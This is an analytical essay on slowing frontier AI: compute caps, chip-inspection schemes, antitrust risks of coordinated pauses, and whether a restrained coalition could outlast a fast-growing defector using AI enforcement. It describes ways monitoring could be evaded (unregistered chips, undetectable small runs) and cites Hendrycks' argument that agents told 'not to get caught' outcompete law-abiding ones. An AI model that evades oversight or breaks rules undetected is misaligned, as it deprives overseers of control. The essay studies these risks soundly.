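Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need huge buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that self-improving AI depends so heavily on new capacity that even this coarse limit would delay it significantly. Satellites and electricity records could reveal most violations. But the proposal limits inputs, like the four-loom rule in Bruges,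 and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. It also wouldn't stop existing data centres from switching from serving customers to training models.

Better training methods are the hardest part of AI development to control, because they can come from small experiments. Suppose a treaty banned training runs on more than 10,000 chips, and better methods cut the number of chips needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would fit under the limit in a little over two years. To keep restricting the same capabilities, the parties would have to lower the limit regularly and agree each time on how much methods had improved.

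AI agents may speed up AI research while leaving little for an inspector to find. In one test, Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Its best model averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and a newer one managed about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speedups. In another experiment, its agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, but the computing cost only about $18,000, and a project that small could not be detected from its electricity use.

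Governments can stop a company from releasing a model more easily than from developing one. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the American government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. A ban on sales, like an import barrier, reduces the reward for breaking a limit, but a company or an army that keeps its model to itself still has its strategic lead.

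### Catching a secret training run

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out one of the most detailed plans for checking what chips have been used for. The title refers to a language model called Chinchilla. The plan has three parts.

First, every advanced chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on, which is a short code computed from the numbers that make up the model but does not reveal them. Second, the chip's owner keeps records of every large training run, including the data, the program and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the owner has to show which run produced it, and the inspectors can repeat small parts of that run to check. Third, governments track each chip from the factory, so inspectors can choose chips at random and know none are missing.

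Sampling makes chip inspections practical and gives inspectors a better way to detect violations than cartels had when they exchanged monthly sales figures. If a country has a million registered chips and somebody uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%.

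If the 10,000 chips were never registered, the chance of detection is zero. The plan therefore depends on a complete count of chips, and governments have already let chips go untracked for years. It also needs chips that even an owner with a state's resources cannot tamper with. In some newer training methods, a model generates huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the good ones. Most of that work looks like serving customers, so inspectors would have to check far more than the fingerprints of models in training. The plan also can't detect better methods. Some drafts of an international treaty would therefore ban certain kinds of research as well, but it is harder to inspect researchers' thinking than the past use of their chips.

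Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". But verification does not have to be perfect. In the second column of the table, a company that races alone gains 100 but loses 200 in expected danger, so it already has a reason not to race, and even a modest chance of being caught adds to that reason. In the first column, it gains 60 by racing, so an inspector who catches it half the time must be able to impose a penalty of more than 120 to deter it.

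### How long before outsiders catch up

If only the leading AI developers keep a limit, it is effective only until other developers reach their level. These include the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the leaders.

Suppose the best open model is six months behind the leaders. If the leaders stopped and the outsiders kept their pace, the outsiders would catch up in six months. If the leaders halved their pace instead, it would take a year.

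The gap between the leading AI companies and outsiders is hard to measure. It is wider than it looks from public models, because the leaders have stronger models that they haven't released. Outsiders also learn from the leaders' published research and the output of their models, and might slow down when the leaders do. But a gap of only a few months would leave very little time to detect a breach, argue about it and respond. Published model weights can't be recalled, so a single release can undo a limit for everyone.

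Unlike a promise among a few companies, a limit on chips would also slow outsiders, which is its main advantage. But a government has to impose the limit, and the limit works only to the extent that outsiders still need chips from makers the government can control.

### When a pause looks like a cartel in law

American companies face a legal problem before any of these practical ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under the "rule of reason". But they condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the reasons for them. An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead thinks a joint pause could easily look like one.

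The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the weakest version of the scheme, each company decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this version because the companies have made no agreement. A formal agreement is the riskiest version. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed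 test would still hold back another company's product.

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement. Secret cartels kept few records to avoid this problem, but AI developers who agree to a safety limit can't do the same, because outsiders have to be able to verify the limit.

It is also unclear whether a court would accept safety as a justification. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could answer that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products, whereas the engineers' customers could choose whom to hire. Felstead thinks that courts might be more lenient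 for this reason, but that a company's lawyers would still fear years of litigation and triple damages.

That litigation began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI would escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies governed its safety.

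According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, which is weaker evidence because it asks the government to act, and American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show that the companies made an agreement at all. An antitrust lawyer would find it suspicious that several executives praised the same essay on the same day, but this does not show what each of them promised to do. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers.

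Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. Felstead would amend a law that protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could extend it to those that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for its view of a plan in advance.

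A law that required every developer to stop at a given level of capability would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. It would also cover American companies that did not want to join a voluntary agreement.

### Whom a limit would favour

Critics think the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the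 Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

History gives these critics a good deal of support. Basel's ribbon merchants asked for limits once they owned the looms, and the American steel code of the 1930s protected every existing mill by banning new ones. A ceiling on new data centres would similarly favour whoever has already built the most. A limit on the most capable models, however, restrains the leader first and leaves smaller companies free to catch up, as long as the rules do not also require inspections they can't afford. If a proposal would burden the leader more than its rivals, the charge that it is meant to shut out competitors is much weaker.

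Other critics fear that a limit would let countries that do not join, above all China, take the lead. AI companies share this worry, and Anthropic says that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The economic stakes also make governments reluctant to limit AI. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

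It is hard to answer both objections at once. If outsiders can catch up within months, a limit that binds only the present leaders will not protect their lead for long and will do little for safety. A lasting limit has to bind outsiders too, and it may then keep smaller companies and poorer countries behind for as long as it holds. Producers of most commodities faced the same choice, but they could at least offer newcomers a share of a higher price. AI companies would have to offer something else, such as access to the leaders' existing models or chips for permitted uses.

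### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

The largest public commitment so far is much weaker than any of these limits. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

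The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google stayed out even though the head of its AI laboratory had publicly backed Amodei's proposal two months earlier. The absence of the two governments matters more, because Washington and Beijing could order most of the relevant companies to stop. Most of the leading developers are American, and China's open-weight models are catching up with them. The British rubber growers had a similar problem when the Dutch refused to limit their own colony's output, but the British territories at least produced most of the world's rubber.

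## Whether a restrained majority could last among actors with advanced AI

Suppose governments and companies with 99% of the world's resources agreed to expand more slowly than they could, but the owner of the other 1% refused and grew as fast as possible. Some writers think competition makes it impossible for such restraint to last, however large the majority is at the start.

### How selection would work

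The argument has four premises. Actors differ in how much they put into growth. Those who put in more end up with a larger share of resources. They or their successors keep putting in more. Nobody outside the contest stops them. If all four premises hold for long enough, the fastest growers will own nearly everything, even if almost everyone else would have preferred slower growth.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) illustrates this with rats that reach an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. One group then gives up art to search for food, and fewer of its members die. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and the rats are as hungry as before.

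Alexander lists four things that slow this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. He also grants that real evolution is less harsh than his island, and one of his own cases shows how the argument can fail. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, calculated that it could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations if its couples had eight children and everyone else had two. The arithmetic is right, since the movement would grow 64-fold. But about 80% of very religious children leave their church as adults, and if Quiverfull lost children at that rate, it would shrink by a fifth each generation.

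AI agents would not drift away like this, because a copy of a trained model starts with the same behavior as the original. But Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems meet all the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, each generation resembles the last, and some designs spread faster than others. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. Companies will copy the designs that earn the most, so selfish agents can spread even if nobody wants them.

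Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative and accepts that the strength of the selection is an open question. This matters because his conditions guarantee only that some designs will spread, not that the most ruthless will. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced friendly dogs, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that nobody outside the contest intervenes. Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AIs could join with people to restrain any AI that tries to dominate, but adds that this would be useless against one stronger than all the rest combined.

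The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that writers on this subject often confuse two problems. One is like an arms race, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals and so could gain from a deal. The other is that some goals may themselves give an actor a competitive advantage. His main example is an actor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up one galaxy let a fleet reach the next one 1% faster, a locust would burn it, while an actor with any other use for that galaxy might not. Side payments cannot persuade a locust to hold back, because it values nothing more than growth.

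Carlsmith admits that he picked this value system because it is hard to deal with, and that real competition may never produce it. He also does not think competitors fall into a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land. He came to regret the word "locust" because such actors would probably be highly intelligent and might be conscious, and he leaves open whether their world would be worthless. He still tentatively thinks that the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least competition from actors like these.

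### How long a small defector takes to catch up

If growth rates stay constant, the time a defector needs is

years = ln(target ratio / starting ratio) / ln((1 + defector's growth) / (1 + coalition's growth))

where the ratio is the defector's resources divided by the coalition's. It is 1/99 at the start, 1/9 when the defector has a tenth of the total, and 1 when the two sides are equal.

| Coalition's yearly growth | Defector's yearly growth | Time until the defector has a tenth | Time until it matches the coalition |
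|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 246 years | 471 years |
| 2% | 10% | 32 years | 61 years |
| 10% | 100% | 4 years | 8 years |

The coalition has to notice the defector, agree on a response and carry it out within these times, and preferably before the defector has a tenth of the total. If the coalition notices only when the defector has 5%, it has about ten years before the defector reaches a tenth at growth rates of 2% and 10%, and 15 months if the defector doubles every year. For comparison, the Holy Roman Empire issued its decree against the ribbon loom 18 years after the loom reached Basel.

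Keeping defectors small at the start delays them less the faster they grow. Starting with 0.1% of resources instead of 1% delays a defector by about 31 years if it grows 10% a year, but by less than four if it doubles every year.

Assuming constant growth rates can mislead in both directions. Growth usually slows as a producer runs short of customers, land, electricity or chips. Growth in the number of ribbon looms in Basel, for example, slowed from 12% a year to 2.4% after 20 years. If a defector's growth slowed in the same way, it would need about 155 years to reach a tenth of the total against a coalition growing at 2%, compared with 26 years at a steady 12%. A coalition with 99% of the resources could also refuse to trade with the defector. But growth could speed up if AI improves AI. If the defector's first doubling took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the last, it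 would overtake a coalition growing at 10% in just under two years.

The formula also treats the coalition as a single block. If members see the defector prospering and leave to do the same, the defectors' combined share will rise faster than any one of them grows.

### Copying the fast growers

A patient actor can copy a fast-growing actor's methods while keeping its own aims. AI researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Paul Christiano borrowed from mathematics. Someone who wants to fill the world with art and someone who wants to fill it with paper clips both need energy, computers and security first, so they can behave identically until they have these resources and differ only in how they use them. If the coalition raises its growth to 10% as soon as the defector does, the defector's share stays at 1%.

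A coalition that grows as fast as the defector can preserve its aims, but it gives up its limit on productive capacity. It could instead learn the defector's methods without using them, much as Saudi Arabia kept spare oil capacity. The defector would then have less to gain from expanding if it expected the coalition to match it. But if the coalition is holding back because developing better AI is dangerous, learning the methods may carry most of that danger.

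A defector with better agents is harder to copy because the coalition first has to buy, steal or rediscover what makes them better. A single delay does limited damage. If the coalition takes two years to match the growth rate of a defector that doubles every year, the defector's share rises from 1% to about 3% and then levels off. But if the defector keeps finding faster methods, the coalition is always matching an old growth rate, and the coalition's share keeps falling.

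The coalition may also have to give up some of its aims to copy certain advantages. Carlsmith's examples of these advantages include a willingness to lie or steal, having no fragile humans to protect, and not caring whether one's successors share one's values. Suppose a defector starts with 1% of the total and grows by 10% a year, while the coalition's scruples reduce its own growth by a tenth, to 9%. The defector then needs about 260 years to reach a tenth of the total. If the rates are 100% and 90% instead, it needs about 47 years.

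Competition can also reward cooperation. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has taken over. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. Groups that punish cheats also tend to beat loners, and Millidge traces human kindness and anger at cheats to this advantage. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that assuming they are 95% selfish would be enough to change his gloomy conclusion.

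These are good reasons to doubt that competition destroys everything people value, but they do less to show that a limit can last. Many kinds of plankton coexist in the ocean, yet they still multiply whenever they can. Millidge also thinks cooperation depends on roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated, so it could fail if a defector with much better agents became far more powerful than the others. He notes, though, that being stronger than any other actor is far from being stronger than all of them combined. A defector with a tenth of the world's resources could be stronger than any single member of the coalition and still lose to the whole coalition.

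### Cheap defence and unclaimed resources

If defence were much easier than attack, the coalition could let the defector outgrow it, but the defector would keep growing, so this would only add a fixed number of years before it could conquer the coalition. If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win, the defector must hold three quarters of total resources. This takes 75 years instead of 61 if the coalition grows at 2% a year and the defector at 10%, and 9.5 years instead of just under eight if the defector doubles every year. Even if an attacker needs a hundred times the defender's resources, the times are only 122 and 15 years.

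Defence helps the coalition much more when its members already own every useful site and energy source. If they can hold these using few resources, the defector has nowhere to expand. Some people expect this to be true of space, because distant places take a lot of resources to reach and whoever arrives first could protect them with a small part of what they contain. Someone replying to Carlsmith put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%. Carlsmith often hears people say this with confidence, but is less sure that anyone knows.

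But a coalition that limits its own expansion leaves more for others to claim, and easy defence would then protect the defector's gains too. The argument from easy defence therefore suits a majority that expands first and restrains itself later. A majority that holds back from the start might be safe at home and still end up owning a tiny share of everything, much as happened to the German ribbon weavers.

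A defector with better agents might also find a kind of attack the coalition had not prepared for. Past wars are a poor guide to whether attack or defence would then be easier.

### Policing from an early lead

The coalition starts with 99 times the defector's resources, so it could use some of them to stop the defector from expanding. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes in detail how this might work for an institution with uncontested military and economic power, run by AI systems that are at least as capable as people and reliably share its goals. To stay in control, the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it does not govern.

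In an extreme version of surveillance, each person would have an AI watching them all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's annual output. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The annual cost per person would fall below $2,500 after two decades at the slowest of these rates, or below $300 after one decade at the fastest. The researchers think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

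AI agents may be harder to monitor than people. A defector could run millions of them, and a supervisor may not understand what a far more capable system is doing. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning anything better. A coalition formed to slow AI down might therefore need the best AI for enforcement. Its larger supply of chips would help at first. If it had 99 times as many chips as the defector, but the defector's agents got ten times as much work out of each chip, the coalition could still do about ten times as much work. But it would lose that lead if the defector's agents kept improving and its own did not.

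The members also have to agree to act while the defector still looks harmless. Each would rather leave the policing to the others, and some may want to trade with the defector. The British shipping conferences let most newcomers in, which worked because those newcomers wanted a share of the cartel's profits. Admitting a defector that wants to expand without limit would not work, because it would take its share and keep expanding.

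Alexander doubts that a partial coalition can work. He compares it to a walled garden whose neighbours keep competing, so its owners must lose, compete too, or spend more and more on the wall. He prefers a single power above all competition, and hopes it will be an AI that shares human values.

### Commitments that outlast the people who made them

The coalition would also have to keep policing for as long as anyone could defect. By the lower Finnish estimate, about one cartel in eight broke up each year. An agreement with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make institutions this durable. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

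Written rules leave room for dispute when circumstances change, so the institution would store its goals in AI minds that could judge new cases. It would keep copies of these minds in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would be wrong in about one case in 100,000. Before an important decision, the institution could also start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask whether the plan still fitted the original goals. Other AI systems could test the ones doing everyday work and reset any whose goals had shifted.

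Rival powers could commit themselves to a deal by jointly building an AI that represents their compromise and giving it the power to enforce that compromise. In the two-firm example, the efficient firm kept paying its partner only because it expected to need the arrangement later. A shared enforcer could make it keep paying after that reason was gone.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called this kind of permanence a weak point in his case for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but it argues only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, but say their arguments more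 firmly support a probability of at least 20%.

The larger problem for a coalition with a rising competitor is that the argument assumes the institution is already dominant. It explains how a dominant institution could stay ahead much better than it explains how a restrained majority could become dominant. A defector with better agents might also defeat the safeguards by finding a flaw that all the AI copies share. If one misleading argument fools all five judges, a majority vote gives no protection. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, because a hack might do more damage if power is centralised.

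### Where guilds and cartels are a poor guide

A coalition that obtained the files of a defector's best AI model could run thousands of equally skilled copies as soon as it had the chips. Because files are easy to steal, a defector could catch up with the coalition in the same way. Guilds and cartels could not copy their best worker and had to hire or train another, as the late adopters of the ribbon loom did.

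Governments that agreed to limit production could not bind their successors. OPEC, for example, could not stop the UAE from leaving. An AI enforcer could hold a country to its promise even after the country changed its mind, as long as the country could not switch the enforcer off.

Past enforcers could not watch every workshop, and few complaints under the American industry codes of the 1930s reached a court. AI inspectors could read every complaint and check most of the factories. The short lives of most cartels are therefore weak evidence that an agreement enforced by advanced AI would also be short-lived.

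However, the historical cases may make restraint look easier than it would be with advanced AI. The number of looms in Basel took 116 years to grow a hundredfold, and nobody in that trade had to respond to a competitor that doubled its capacity every year. The defectors in those cases also wanted money, so the others could often buy them off or offer them a quota. The selection argument is most worrying when applied to actors who would refuse both.

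### What a limit nobody can break would cost

An institution that could stop every defector could also stop everyone who opposed it for good reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that such an institution could be a catastrophe if it adopted bad values and could not change them. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or join a revolt, but an institution run by loyal AI systems would not need them.

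An AI institution would not have to go through succession, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, so coups and revolts may matter more than old age. A sufficiently powerful AI institution could prevent coups and revolts too.

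Even a well-meaning authority could do lasting harm. Carlsmith lists "the vices of guilds and monopolies" and an end to experiment and discovery among the dangers of controlling competition. Hendrycks notes that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its goals would have reflected the racism and sexism of the time. A permanent authority set up today could preserve mistakes that people have not yet recognised.

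Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also start with only enough stability to last a few decades, which its members could extend as they became surer of what they wanted. Both ideas leave room to correct mistakes, but a defector might exploit this by using skilled AI agents to persuade voters to relax the limit, or by waiting for it to expire. If the members let the limit lapse and took four years to agree on a new one, a defector that doubled every year could go from 1% of the world's resources to a tenth.
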